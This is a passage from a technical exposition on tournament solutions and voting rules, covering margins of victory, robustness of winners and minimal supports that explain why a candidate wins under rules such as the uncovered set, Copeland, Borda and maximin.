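In T, separating f from b takes three reversals, while separating b from f takes one, because only c beats f. The difference is two, the same as the difference between f's four wins and b's two.

The proof of the identity uses the fact that a minimum cut is as large as the largest collection of paths that share no results. We can always choose this collection to include every path of one or two steps. Any longer path in it from x to y must then go first to a candidate whom both x and y beat, and reach y from a candidate who beats both. Swapping x and y at its ends gives a path from y to x. The two directions therefore have equally many long paths, so the difference between the minimum cuts comes from the short ones. There is a short path from x to y for each candidate that x beats and y does not, including y itself if x beats y. The same holds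 with x and y swapped, and subtracting the two counts gives the difference in wins.

Now suppose that x and y are both in the top cycle and x has at least as many wins as y. The smallest reversal set that removes x cuts x off from some candidate t. If the set also cuts y off from t, it removes y too, so y's margin is at most x's. Otherwise, y still reaches t, so x cannot reach y, and the set is a cut from x to y. By the identity, a cut from y to x needs at most as many reversals, so y's margin is again at most x's.

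Copeland margins can differ between candidates with equal scores, and can rank one of them lower because it beat the leader. Brill and colleagues give an example with seven candidates in which z leads with five wins and loses only to x. Candidates x and y have three wins each. If y reverses its loss to z, y and z tie on four wins, so y's margin is −1. Candidate x already beats z, so it needs two more wins to tie, and its margin is −2.

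Under Borda, margins can even rank candidates in the opposite order to their scores. In an example by Döring and Peters with ten voters, a has 20 points, x has 15 and y has 14. Candidate x already has all ten votes against a, so each further vote closes the gap by only one point, and x needs five. Candidate y needs only three, because moving three votes from a to y brings both to 17 points. Döring and Peters call this ordering odd, since good results against the Borda winner make a high margin harder to achieve. This happens because distance to victory is used to measure quality, and a candidate who already has the most useful votes can gain only less useful ones.

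The disagreement is better justified for the uncovered set and the Banks set. Brill and colleagues construct a tournament with nine candidates, including p, q, r and s. The strongest three form a cycle, in which p beats q, q beats r, and r beats p. Each of these three loses to s but beats the other five candidates.

| Candidate | Beats | Wins | Margin in the uncovered set |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, q, r | one another in a cycle, and the other five | 6 each | 1 |
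| s | p, q and r | 3 | 2 |
| the other five | s, and some of one another | 1 to 4 | at most 1 |

Candidate s has fewer wins than some of the other five but a higher margin. It reaches each of p, q and r both directly and through another of the three, and reaches everyone else in three ways. Each of the other five can reach p only through s, so a single reversal breaks that route. Counting wins treats all opponents as equally strong, whereas s has a higher margin here because it beats the three strongest candidates.

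Brill and colleagues argue that failing degree-consistency is not necessarily a fault, because a ranking that always agreed with the number of wins would add little to that count and would often take much more work to compute. The top cycle is an example, since its margins can only merge groups of candidates that Copeland scores separate.

When margins and win counts rank candidates differently, the importance of the disagreement depends on its cause. With the uncovered set, it can reflect the strength of the opponents a candidate beat. With k-kings, the number of wins can be almost irrelevant to the margin. Brill and colleagues construct tournaments where a candidate with 101 wins has a margin of at least 51, while another has a margin of 1 however many wins it has, because its short routes to one opponent all depend on a single result.

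### Ties in large random tournaments

When a fair coin decides each result in a large tournament, the margin of a top-cycle winner, or of a k-king with k of at least four, is usually the smaller of two numbers: its own wins and the fewest losses among the other candidates. The proof uses the facts that every candidate wins between 49 and 51 percent of its comparisons with high probability, and that there are many wins in both directions between any two large groups of candidates.

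Suppose a cut from x to y is smaller than both the number of x's wins and the number of y's defeats. If many of x's wins and many of y's defeats remain, the candidates x still beats and those who still beat y have too many results between them for the cut to remove them all. If the cut removes nearly all of x's wins, at least one remains, and the candidate x still beats has many wins of its own, which leaves a path of at most four steps from x to y. The same argument works from the other end if the cut removes nearly all of y's defeats.

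The formula also shows when margins leave large ties. Suppose one candidate has fewer defeats than anyone else. For every other candidate, the formula uses that lowest number of defeats, unless the candidate has fewer wins than that. For the leader it uses the second-lowest number, so the leader alone has the highest margin, as f does in T. But if two candidates share the fewest defeats, every candidate with at least that many wins gets the same margin, and most of the candidates can tie for first place.

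### Experiments with candidates' margins

In *Margin of Victory in Tournaments*, Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong (2020) tested how well margins separate candidates. They generated 100 tournaments for each combination of six random models and six sizes (5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 candidates).

Two of the models produce results directly. One tosses a fair coin for each pair, while the other starts from a hidden ranking and makes the better candidate more likely to win. The other four models generate the preferences of 51 voters and take the majority result for each pair:

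- In the voter version of the hidden-ranking model, each voter judges every pair separately, so a voter's preferences may contain cycles.
- In the impartial culture model, every voter draws a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely.
- In the urn model, each ranking a voter draws goes back into the urn with extra copies, so later voters are more likely to draw it too.
- In the Mallows model, rankings closer to a hidden true ranking are more likely.

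For the top cycle and 3-kings, a single candidate had the highest margin in about 73 percent of the tournaments. In the rest, many candidates usually tied for the highest margin. The average number of candidates with the highest margin therefore grew with the total number of candidates, to slightly less than half the number of winners. Margins usually either settle the choice or barely narrow it, which this average obscures. The coin-toss formula predicts this pattern, but it appeared in the other models too.

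For the uncovered set, the group of candidates with the highest margin stayed small in tournaments of every size. It averaged about 2 candidates in the coin-toss model and the two hidden-ranking models, and about 1.4 in the three models based on rankings. Choosing the candidates with the highest margin is therefore almost as decisive as the Copeland rule.

The uncovered set's margins are less useful for ranking losers. They took fewer distinct values than Copeland scores did, and even the lowest margin in a tournament was usually −1 or −2. With 30 candidates, the theoretical limit is about −5. Losers are therefore often tied with each other even when the winners are well separated, which matters if an organisation needs a full ranking instead of a single choice.

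Döring and Peters extended the experiments to rules that use vote counts. They used the same six models and sizes, with 10, 51 and 100 voters, which gave 10,800 tournaments. They computed margins only for winners. Under Borda, Split Cycle and the weighted uncovered set, between one and two winners had the highest margin on average.

This makes little difference for Borda, which nearly always elected one candidate. Split Cycle elected between one and six on average. The weighted uncovered set benefited most. It elected nearly every candidate in some models and a third to a half of them in models based on rankings, and almost all its winners had different margins.

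Döring and Peters also report that the candidates with the highest margins in the weighted uncovered set were almost always those elected by Borda and Split Cycle. This agreement between three different methods is reassuring. It also means that in typical tournaments, someone who only wants a single winner could often get the same answer by adding up Borda scores.

Margin sizes differed sharply between rules. With 30 candidates and 51 voters, the highest Split Cycle margin averaged only two to five votes, although the theoretical maximum is 65. This average fell as the number of candidates rose, while the highest margins under the other two rules increased. Making one defeat count is enough to unseat a Split Cycle winner, and more candidates provide more possible defeats. Döring and Peters conclude that Split Cycle may be a poor choice where bribery is a concern. However, they count changes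 to separate pairwise votes, so their margins do not directly measure how many ballots a briber would need to change.

All of these tournaments came from random models. Some of the models resemble elections more closely than coin tosses do, but none includes the parties, factions and regional differences that shape real votes.

### One way to lose or many

A margin gives the size of the smallest change that removes a winner, but not the number of such changes. In T, c, d and e all have a margin of 1 in the uncovered set, but some can be removed by a change of that size in more ways than others.

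| Candidate | Single reversals that remove it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| c | c's win over f; f's win over d | 2 |
| e | c's win over f; e's wins over c and d | 3 |
| d | c's win over f; d's wins over b and c; b's win over e | 4 |

If one randomly chosen result of the fifteen were wrong, c would drop out with probability 2/15, e with 3/15 and d with 4/15. Brill and colleagues suggest breaking ties by the number of smallest reversal sets, which would rank c above e and e above d. They leave open how hard these numbers are to compute in general.

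The number of smallest reversal sets can matter even when candidates have different margins. Suppose that each result is wrong independently with a small probability ε. A winner with a margin of M and N smallest reversal sets stops winning with a probability of roughly N × ε^M. If ε is small enough, the margin determines the order and N matters only between candidates with equal margins. But once ε exceeds about 2 percent, a candidate with a margin of 2 and fifty smallest reversal sets is at greater risk than one with a margin of 1 and a single such set. The margin is the right measure of security against an opponent who knows exactly which results to change, but the number of reversal sets also matters when errors are random.

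For elections with ballots, *On the Robustness of Winners* (2020) measures the probability that the winner stays the same after a given number of random swaps, where a swap exchanges two neighbouring candidates on one ballot. This probability is the share of all possible sets of that many swaps that do not change the winner. Counting those sets exactly is hard in the worst case, but the method proved useful in experiments. One finding was that candidates' scores are not enough to judge their strength.

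A small plurality election shows how this can happen. Suppose that 36 voters rank A-B-C, 34 rank C-B-A and 30 rank B-A-C. A wins, and C is the closest rival by score. Moving one ballot from A to C would produce a tie. But if each voter has a one-in-five chance of swapping their top two candidates, the expected first-place counts are 34.8 for A, 38 for B and 27.2 for C. B starts last but gains the most from these random errors, because everyone who does not rank B first ranks B second.

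Baumeister and Hogrebe, in *Complexity of Election Evaluation and Probabilistic Robustness*, study the computational complexity of such questions when votes are incomplete or noisy. In one of their models, every completion of the missing preferences is equally likely. In another, each vote varies randomly around a known ranking, as in the Mallows model. A candidate's chance of winning then depends on the whole distribution of possible votes, whereas a margin depends only on the nearest set of votes that changes the result.

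*A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues, 2022) applied random noise to data from the Formula 1 World Championship and from a variant of political elections. Many winners were very sensitive to the noise, and the analysis found patterns that simpler measures could not detect. These results support the objection that a single number can miss important differences between winners.

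Measures based on probability, however, depend on the assumed pattern of errors. Treating every swap as equally likely may suit careless mistakes by voters, but not a scanner that misreads one candidate's column or a late scandal that hurts only one candidate. A margin needs no such assumption, because no change of any kind that is smaller than the margin can remove the winner.

### Electing the candidate with the largest margin

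Because the uncovered set's margins separated winners so well, Brill and colleagues suggest a new rule that elects the uncovered candidate or candidates with the largest margin. In T, this rule elects only f.

The rule takes polynomial time to compute, using the same cut method that computes a winner's margin. It elects a Condorcet winner whenever there is one. It never elects y if every voter prefers another candidate x to y, because x would then beat y and everyone y beats, and so would cover y. Brill and colleagues leave a fuller study of the rule's properties to future work. Whether the rule is monotonic remains open. An extra win never lowers a candidate's own margin, but it can create a new two-step route for a rival and raise the rival's margin too.

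The nine-candidate tournament is a harder test. The rule elects s, which wins only three of its eight comparisons, instead of p, q or r, which win six each. Each of those three has a margin of only 1 because it has just one path of at most two steps to the member of the cycle that beats it. For instance, p's only such path to r goes through q.

This choice is defensible because s beat all three of the strongest candidates. It becomes much harder to defend if we replace the other five candidates with 96 who have the same results against p, q, r and s. Then p, q and r win 97 comparisons each, while s wins three and loses 96. The margins of these four candidates do not change, and no other candidate's margin can exceed 1, so the rule still elects s.

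Random tournaments rarely look like this, so the rule looks much better in the experiments. But the example shows a problem with using security to measure merit. Candidate s has the most secure place in the uncovered set because no single reversal can remove it, yet nearly every other candidate beats s.

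## What a minimal support is and where the idea came from

A margin of victory measures how secure a winner is, but it does not identify the results that guaranteed the win. In example T, five of the fifteen results are enough to put f in the uncovered set, whatever the other ten are. To find such a group, we ask who would be certain to win if we knew only some of the results. Researchers first studied this question for elections with missing votes.

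### Winners who do not depend on the missing votes

In *Voting procedures with incomplete preferences*, Konczak and Lang (2005) considered elections in which some people have not voted yet, a candidate has joined late, or voters have compared only some of the candidates. A necessary winner wins however we fill in the missing preferences, and a possible winner wins for at least one way of filling them in.

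Suppose 1,000 people vote under plurality, and officials have counted all but 150 ballots. If x has 480 votes, y has 300 and the other candidates share 70, then x is a necessary winner, because y would reach only 450 even with all the remaining ballots. Similarly, under any rule that awards fixed points for each position on a ballot, x is a necessary winner if its lowest possible final total is at least as high as the highest possible final total of any rival.

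*Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders* (Xia and Conitzer, 2011) distinguishes a candidate who is certain to be the only winner from one who is certain to be among the winners. Minimal supports use the second, weaker requirement, so a necessary winner may still share first place.

*Possible and Necessary Winners of Partial Tournaments* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2015) applies the idea to partial tournaments, where some pairwise results are missing, such as those of matches still to be played in a sports league. A completion fills in all the missing results, and a necessary winner wins in every completion.

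A tournament can have completions that no completion of the ballots behind it would produce. Suppose one voter ranks a-b-c, another ranks c-b-a, and a third prefers a to b but has not placed c. Then a beats b, and both of c's comparisons are open. The tournament has four completions, but the third voter can produce only three of them. The fourth is the cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, which would require that voter to have cyclical preferences.

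A necessary winner of a partial tournament must win even in such impossible completions, so the requirement is stricter than for partial ballots. It is also easier to check. Aziz and colleagues give polynomial-time tests for Copeland, the top cycle, the uncovered set, Borda and maximin, whereas the same questions about partial ballots are hard for many rules.

For the uncovered set, candidate x is a necessary winner exactly when the known results contain a path of one or two steps from x to every other candidate. If there is no such path to some candidate y, we can let x lose all its open comparisons and let y win its open comparisons against everyone x beats. Then x cannot reach y within two steps.

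### The definition

A minimal support for a winner is a set of actual results that makes that candidate a necessary winner, but would no longer do so if we removed any result from it. Contet and colleagues introduced the concept for tournaments.

In T, f's wins over a, b, d and e, together with e's win over c, form a minimal support for f's place in the uncovered set. Candidate f reaches four rivals directly and c through e. The other ten results could come out in 1,024 ways, and f is in the uncovered set in all of them.

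Each of the five results is necessary because it is the only recorded defeat of one of f's rivals. If we drop e's win over c, then c might beat everyone and be the sole winner. Similarly, if we drop f's win over a, b, d or e, that candidate might beat everyone and be the sole winner.

Another minimal support consists of f's wins over a, b and d; b's win over e; and d's win over c. It leaves out f's win over e because f can reach e through b. A result can therefore be necessary in one support without being necessary for the win.

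To check that a support is minimal, we only need to try dropping each result on its own. Learning more results never undoes a guarantee, so if a smaller part of the set were enough, the set would still be enough after losing any single result outside that part.

### Explanations of a classifier's decisions

The definition adapts the abductive explanation, a concept from research on explaining machine-learning classifiers. A classifier takes a list of features, such as a bank customer's age and income, and assigns a class, such as "approve" or "refuse". An abductive explanation is a minimal set of the actual feature values that guarantees the class whatever the other values are. If the bank would refuse anyone with this customer's income, the income alone explains the refusal.

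Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, note that other researchers call the same thing a PI-explanation or a sufficient reason. The paper's example is a classifier that predicts whether someone will read or skip a text. It predicts "skip" for every long text and "read" for every short text in a new thread. For a short text in an old thread, it predicts "read" only if the author is known.

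Even this small classifier can have two explanations for one decision. When it predicts "read" for a short text by a known author in a new thread, the text's length and the new thread are together enough to explain the prediction. Ignatiev and colleagues give this as the only explanation, but the length and the known author are also enough, because the classifier predicts "read" for a short text by a known author whether or not the thread is new.

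We can treat a voting rule as a classifier whose features are the votes and whose class is the winner. A minimal support is then an abductive explanation in which the features are pairwise comparisons, and it explains why the candidate won. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of facts whose change can alter the outcome, so it explains why the outcome was not different.

### The first attempt used ballots

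The same researchers applied this approach to ballots before they turned to tournaments. *Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Scoring Rules in Voting* (Contet, Grandi and Mengin, 2024) represents an election as a table with one row for each of the n voters and one column for each of the m positions. Each entry is a feature, such as "voter 3 ranks D second". An explanation keeps some entries and leaves the rest blank.

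In their example, four voters rank four candidates under the Borda rule. A wins with seven points, C and D have six each, and B has five. The following seven entries are enough to explain A's win.

| Ballot | Entries kept |
|---|---|
| A-B-C-D | A first, B second |
| B-C-D-A | C second, D third |
| A-D-C-B | A first, D second |
| D-C-A-B | B fourth |

A gets three points from each of the two ballots that rank it first and at least one from the last ballot, because B is at the bottom of it, so A's total is at least seven. Given these entries, B can reach at most six points and C and D at most seven, so A wins or ties. Dropping any entry would allow a rival to overtake A.

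The entries in a row depend on one another, unlike the features of many classifiers. If we know three of the four positions on a ballot, we also know the fourth. Keeping B, C and D in the first row is therefore the same as keeping A, C and D, but a program would count them as two explanations. Contet and colleagues avoid such duplicates by requiring that no row have exactly one blank.

Recording positions makes the test based on lowest and highest totals exact. On each ballot where neither the winner nor a given rival has a recorded position, the winner can take the lowest free place and the rival the highest, so both extremes can occur together. Konczak and Lang had claimed that the test was also exact for partial rankings, but Xia and Conitzer pointed out that it is not. For example, if A and B have equal points from all the other ballots, and we know only that the last ballot ranks A above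 B, then A must finish ahead of B. With four candidates, A's lowest possible place on that ballot is third and B's highest is second. The test combines these two places even though they cannot occur together, so it wrongly allows for a win by B.

To find one explanation, the algorithm starts with the full table and blanks the entries one at a time. It restores an entry if the winner would otherwise stop being a necessary winner. It never needs to try that entry again, because blanking it would have the same effect with even fewer entries left. The procedure takes on the order of nm³ steps, including those needed to avoid duplicates.

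The result depends on the order in which the algorithm tries the entries, and it may not be the smallest explanation. Finding a smallest one takes much longer. The method for doing so collects sets of entries that would put the win in doubt if they were all blank. It then looks for the smallest group of entries that includes at least one from each set. If that group guarantees the win, it is a smallest explanation. Otherwise, the method finds another such set with no entries in the group, adds it to the collection, and repeats the search.

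### Why the ballot explanations came out large

Even small elections can have many explanations. One with four voters has 14 after duplicates are removed, and another with eight voters and four candidates has 3,244.

The smallest explanations are also long. Contet and colleagues prove that under the Borda rule, an explanation must contain at least

n − ⌊n/m⌋

entries. With four candidates and 1,000 voters, that is 750 entries.

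The proof adds up the winner's worst-case leads over all m − 1 rivals. A blank ballot might put the winner last and any given rival first, so it contributes −(m − 1)² to the total. If we know the winner is first on the ballot, the lead over each rival is at least one point, and the contribution rises to m − 1. That single entry raises the total by m(m − 1), and no other choice of entries raises it by more per entry. The total for all n ballots starts at −n(m − 1)² and must reach at least zero, so an explanation needs at least n(m − 1)/m entries, rounded up. An explanation this short exists if the winner is first on enough ballots.

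The simulations covered 146 elections with twelve voters and four candidates. Ten came from each of fourteen random models, and the other six were reference cases. Larger elections took too long to compute.

When all twelve ballots were identical, the smallest explanation used nine of the 48 entries, which is the lower bound. Explanations were largest for ballots spread evenly over all rankings and for an election in which half the voters had the exact reverse of the other half's ranking. Elections from the impartial culture model also tended to need large explanations.

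More surprisingly, Conitzer's model produced large explanations while Walsh's produced small ones, although both use single-peaked preferences. In such preferences, the candidates stand on a line and, on each side of their favourite, voters prefer the candidates nearer to it. The results probably differ because Conitzer's model makes every candidate equally likely to be a voter's favourite, while Walsh's makes every single-peaked ranking equally likely, which favours candidates in the middle and so produces more agreement.

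Across all 146 elections, explanations were shorter when the winner had a larger Borda lead over the runner-up (rank correlation −0.83). Contet and colleagues call this lead the margin of victory, although it is only a gap in points. Explanations were also shorter when voters agreed more, as measured by the average majority margin across all pairs of candidates (rank correlation −0.76). Both findings make sense, since a close contest requires more information to separate the candidates.

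The explanations are long mainly because of the choice of features. Each feature describes one position on one voter's ballot, so it can do little to settle an election with many voters. Contet and colleagues concluded that these explanations were too numerous and too large to tell people why a candidate won. They suggested looking for a more compact representation based on majority comparisons.

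### What tournaments change

With four candidates and 1,000 voters, the table of ballots has 4,000 entries, but a tournament has only six results. For rules that use only who beats whom, the length of an explanation therefore doesn't depend on the number of voters. A minimal support also doesn't identify individual voters, and it can explain the result of a league, which has no ballots.

Pairwise results are also independent features, because any combination of them is a valid tournament. Their independence removes the duplicates that complicated the ballot algorithms.

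The disadvantage is that a support cannot use the consistency of voters' rankings. In example W, all five voters rank a above d and two rank d above b, so at least two must rank a above b. If a's win depends on those two votes, the support still has to list them.

Rules that use the vote counts need a slightly different definition. A support now records some number of votes for one candidate over another, up to the actual number. A completion distributes the remaining votes in each pair in any way, and the support is minimal if lowering any recorded number by one would break the guarantee. Its size is the total number of votes it records, where each vote is one voter's preference between two candidates. With one voter, this matches the definition for ordinary tournaments.

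The maximin rule elects the candidate who gets the most votes in their worst pairwise comparison. Here are two minimal supports for a's win in W under this rule.

| Votes recorded | Actual number | Smaller support | Larger support |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| a over c | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| a over d | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| b over c | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| b over d | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | 9 | 13 |

The smaller support guarantees a maximin score of at least three for a. Each rival gets at most two votes against a, so none can score more than two. Two of a's five votes against d are unnecessary.

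The larger support guarantees only a score of two for a. In it, b loses to a, and c and d lose to b, so no rival can score more than two. This allows a tie for first place, although a is the only winner in W. We cannot drop any vote from this larger support, so a minimal support is not always a smallest minimal support, meaning one that records the fewest votes.

In weighted tournaments, the number of votes in a support can still grow with the size of the electorate. But a single statement, such as "at least three of the five voters prefer a to b", can cover many votes. Three such statements cover all nine votes in the smaller support.

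### Choosing among many supports

The number of minimal supports can grow exponentially with the number of candidates. Suppose that w beats x and y, and that x and y each beat the same twenty other candidates. A minimal support for w's place in the uncovered set can consist of w's wins over x and y and, for each of the twenty, a win over that candidate by either x or y. This gives 2²⁰ supports, or more than a million.

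No minimal support can contain another, since the larger one would then have unnecessary results. A collection of sets with this property is called a Sperner family, and a theorem Sperner published in 1928 limits its size. For a tournament with fifteen results, the limit is 6,435 supports. The actual number may be far smaller. In T, f has twenty minimal supports for its place in the uncovered set.

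Contet and colleagues prefer supports with the fewest comparisons, because these are quicker to read and verify. For instance, anyone who doubts a league table would have fewer matches to rewatch. The researchers suggest two ways to choose among supports of the same size, depending on the rule.

For rules based on paths, such as the top cycle and the uncovered set, they choose a support with the shortest possible path from the winner to every other candidate. All twenty of f's supports in T contain five results, so we can't choose between them by size. Requiring the shortest paths leaves only two. Both include all four of f's wins, and they differ only in whether f reaches c through e or through d. The support in which f reaches e through b is excluded because f beats e directly.

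For Copeland, Borda and maximin, which score each candidate, they choose from the smallest supports one in which the winner has the most wins. Suppose we ignore the vote counts in W and apply the Copeland rule. Candidate a's wins over b, c and d form a support with three results. Another support of the same size consists of a's wins over b and c and c's win over d, because a then has at least two wins and nobody else can have more than two. They would choose the first support because a has three wins in it rather than two. It also shows that a is the Condorcet winner.

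These preferences are judgments about what makes an explanation clear. All minimal supports guarantee the win equally well, but a reader might find a slightly longer support with a simple pattern easier to follow than the shortest one.

### Explaining why a candidate lost

A minimal support for f does not necessarily explain why b loses, since several candidates can win. *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions* (Contet, Grandi and Mengin, 2026) therefore applies the same idea to losing candidates. A necessary loser is a candidate who loses in every completion of a partial tournament. A destructive minimal support is a set of actual results that makes a candidate a necessary loser, but would no longer do so if any result were removed.

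Under Copeland, any three of a's defeats in T form such a support for a, because they leave a with at most two wins and a Copeland winner among six candidates has at least three. These defeats explain why a did not win without identifying who finished ahead of a.

One destructive support for b's absence from the uncovered set consists of f's wins over a, b, d and e, and c's win over b. With these results, f beats b and everyone b could beat, so f covers b whatever the other results are. Four of these five results also appear in the first support for f.

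## How large minimal supports are and how to compute them

Contet and colleagues worked out the size of the smallest minimal support under six rules. It contains m − 1 results for the top cycle and the uncovered set, but almost the whole tournament for a Copeland winner who ties with everyone. Finding a smallest minimal support takes polynomial time under every rule they studied except the weighted uncovered set.

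### Top cycle and uncovered set

Suppose we know only some of the results. A candidate's distance from x is the number of steps in the shortest chain of known wins from x to that candidate, or infinite if there is no such chain. We can fill in each missing result by letting the more distant candidate win, or either candidate if they are equally distant. None of these new wins leads from a candidate to a more distant one, so every distance stays the same.

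Candidate x is therefore a necessary winner under the top cycle exactly when the known results contain a chain from x to every other candidate. For the uncovered set, each chain can have at most two steps. The same argument works for the k-kings with chains of at most k steps, though Contet and colleagues do not cover this case.

It follows that every minimal support contains exactly m − 1 results. Every candidate other than x must have at least one known defeat, at the end of its chain, so a support contains at least m − 1 results. From any set that guarantees the win, we can keep just one defeat for each candidate other than x, by a candidate one step closer to x. These m − 1 results preserve every distance from x, so they still guarantee the win, and a minimal support contains no others.

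So in a minimal support, x has no defeats and every other candidate has exactly one. The support is a tree rooted at x, with a single path from x to each other candidate. Contet and colleagues prove the same thing by showing that a second path to any candidate would make some result redundant.

In example T, where f beats a, b, d and e, each tree for f has five results. To count the trees for the top cycle, we choose one defeat for each of the other candidates. Candidate a has five defeats, b has three, and c, d and e have two each, which gives 120 combinations. In 25 of them, some candidates form a loop that f cannot reach. The other 95 are f's minimal supports for the top cycle. For the uncovered set, f has 20.

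Breadth-first search finds one of these trees. It starts with x, adds every candidate x beats, then adds every new candidate that those candidates beat, and so on. The search takes on the order of m² steps and gives the shortest path from x to each candidate, which is the kind of support Contet and colleagues prefer.

### Copeland

As with ballots, x is a necessary winner under Copeland when its lowest possible score is at least as high as every rival's highest. Its lowest score is the number of its wins in the support, and a rival's highest is m − 1 minus the number of the rival's defeats there. The test is exact because both scores occur in the same completion when x loses all its open comparisons and the rival wins all of its own.

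Candidate f has four wins in T, so no support can guarantee it a score above four. A rival with no defeat in the support could still win all five of its comparisons, so the support must contain a defeat for each of the five rivals. Each result is a defeat for only one candidate, so the support needs at least five results. Five are enough, because f's four wins and e's win over c form a support.

In general, if x has s wins and is not a Condorcet winner, each rival needs at least m − 1 − s recorded defeats. Leaving out one of x's wins would only increase that number. No rival scores more than s, so each has enough actual defeats, and the smallest support contains

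(m − 1)(m − 1 − s)

results. A Condorcet winner needs m − 1. So does a winner with one defeat, like f, and each further defeat adds another m − 1 results.

To build a smallest support, the algorithm takes all of x's wins and then adds defeats for each rival until that rival has m − 1 − s defeats. If m is odd and all candidates have the same number of wins, the support contains every result except x's own defeats. With 101 candidates, that is 5,000 of the 5,050 results.

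Some minimal Copeland supports are larger. Deleting one fact at a time, as described earlier for ballots, can miss the smallest support. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) reports the same problem for explanations of decisions by AI systems.

Suppose we apply this method to T and first try to delete f's win over a. The deletion succeeds, because f still has three recorded wins and no rival can exceed three while all the other results are known. But f is now guaranteed only three wins, so each rival needs two recorded defeats, and we end with ten results. If we try to delete f's wins last, we end with five. Under the top cycle and the uncovered set, the order of deletion does not affect the size of the support, because all minimal supports are equally large.

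### Maximin

A maximin support must guarantee x some score t and stop every rival from scoring more than t. Guaranteeing x's score takes at least t recorded votes for x against each opponent. A rival's score is its worst result, so limiting it to t only takes at least n − t recorded votes for a single opponent over that rival.

The support needs fewer votes for rivals against whom x itself won at least n − t votes. If t is at most n/2, recording n − t of those votes meets both requirements. For any other rival, we need t votes for x and n − t votes for someone else, for a total of n. Raising t up to n/2 never makes the support larger. Above n/2, the guaranteed score requires more votes than the heavy defeats do.

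The best choice of t is therefore the smaller of x's actual score and n/2 rounded down. If x won at least n − t votes against k of its rivals, the smallest support contains

n(m − 1) − tk

votes. In example W, which has five voters, a beats b and c by 3–2 and d by 5–0. Its score is three, so t is two, and it won at least three votes against all three rivals. The formula gives 15 − 6 = 9, the size of the smaller maximin support shown earlier.

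A Condorcet winner always has the smallest support the rule allows, which contains half the votes, rounded up, against each opponent. When several candidates tie, their supports can differ in size. For example, candidates c, d, e and f all have a maximin score of one under the three ballots behind T. Candidate f needs 11 votes in its support because it won at least two votes against each of four rivals. The other three candidates each need 12 because they won at least two votes against only three rivals.

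### Borda and an error in the published formula

The Borda test has the same form as the Copeland test. Candidate x's lowest possible total is the number of votes recorded for it, and a rival's highest possible total is n(m − 1) minus the votes recorded against that rival. So x is a necessary winner exactly when, for every rival, the votes recorded for x and the votes recorded against that rival add up to at least n(m − 1).

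A vote for x over y counts twice towards the condition for y and once towards the condition for every other rival, while a vote for a third candidate over y counts once, and only towards the condition for y. The algorithm therefore starts with all the votes x received. If some rival could still overtake x, it adds votes against that rival until they can at most tie. If no rival could overtake x, it removes as many of x's votes as possible, choosing votes over rivals against whom x's guaranteed lead is large enough.

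In W, a has 3 + 3 + 5 = 11 votes, and no candidate can have more than 15. Candidates b and c each have three recorded votes against them, so each could still reach 12. One more vote against each lowers that maximum to 11. Candidate d can reach only 10. The support therefore contains 11 + 2 = 13 votes.

No smaller support exists. If we keep all of a's votes, b and c need at least four votes against them and d already has five, for a total of 13. If we leave out even one of a's votes, each rival needs at least five, for a total of 15.

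But the formula that Contet and colleagues publish gives 12. Let s be the winner's score, D = n(m − 1) − s the number of votes against the winner, and v(y) the number of votes the winner received against y. According to their theorem, the smallest support contains (m − 1)D votes if the smallest v(y) is at most D. In W, the smallest v(y) is 3 and D is 4, so the condition holds and (m − 1)D = 3 × 4 = 12.

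The theorem's proof adds votes against each rival until each has exactly D votes against it. This is possible only if no rival starts with more than D, so the largest v(y) must be at most D. The theorem, however, requires only that the smallest v(y) be at most D. In W, d already has five votes against it.

The following formula avoids the problem:

- if v(y) ≤ D for at least one rival, the size is the sum of max(v(y), D) over all rivals y;
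- otherwise, it is n(m − 1) − min(⌊n(m − 1)/m⌋, the smallest v(y)).

To check the first case, suppose we leave out j of the winner's votes. We then need D + j votes against every rival instead of D. Leaving the votes out saves at most j, but we need at least j extra votes against any rival whose v(y) was no more than D, so the total cannot fall.

The second case is the same as in the published theorem and holds. If all five voters in an election with four candidates rank x first, x has 15 votes and D is zero. The formula gives 15 − 3 = 12, or four votes against each rival, so x can do without only three votes even though every voter ranks it first.

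The extended version of the paper still contains the error, and the main text of the same researchers' later paper on losing candidates does not correct it. The error does not affect their algorithm, which gives 13 for W, or their Borda example, where no v(y) exceeds D. It does not affect the Copeland formula either, because with one vote per comparison v(y) is never more than one, and D is at least one unless x is a Condorcet winner.

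The error does affect their conclusion that all Borda winners of the same election have equally large smallest supports. Suppose three voters rank x-y-z, one ranks y-x-z and one ranks y-z-x. Candidates x and y tie with seven points each, and D is three for both.

| Winner | Votes against each opponent | Extra votes needed | Size of smallest support |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 against y, 4 against z | none | 7 |
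| y | 2 against x, 5 against z | 1 against x | 8 |

The published formula gives six for both. That is below the paper's own lower bound for any Borda support, n(m − 1)²/m, which here rounds up to seven.

With 1,000 voters and four candidates, this lower bound is 2,250 of the 6,000 pairwise votes. The ballot-based explanations described earlier needed at least 750 of 4,000 entries. So the pairwise version is no shorter if we count each vote separately. But if we group the votes for one candidate over another, as in the maximin example, we never need more than nine numbers to describe a support for four candidates.

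### The weighted uncovered set

To stay in the weighted uncovered set, x needs a route of one or two steps to every rival y. In a support, a direct route needs a majority of votes for x over y. Contet and colleagues require a strict majority, while the definition given earlier also accepts a tie, which matters only when n is even. A route through a third candidate z needs at least n + 1 votes in total for x over z and z over y.

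In W, three direct routes for a would take three votes each, nine in total. But a won all five votes against d, so a rival that loses even one vote to d cannot match a's result against d. Five votes for a over d, one for d over b and one for d over c therefore make a support of only seven votes.

Seven recorded votes is the least possible with five voters and four candidates. With n voters and m candidates, let M be the largest number of votes recorded for x against any one rival. If M is a majority, each of the other m − 2 rivals needs at least n + 1 − M recorded votes against it, whichever route is used. With three or more candidates, the total is smallest when M = n, which gives n + m − 2. If M is not a majority, x has no direct routes and the total is higher.

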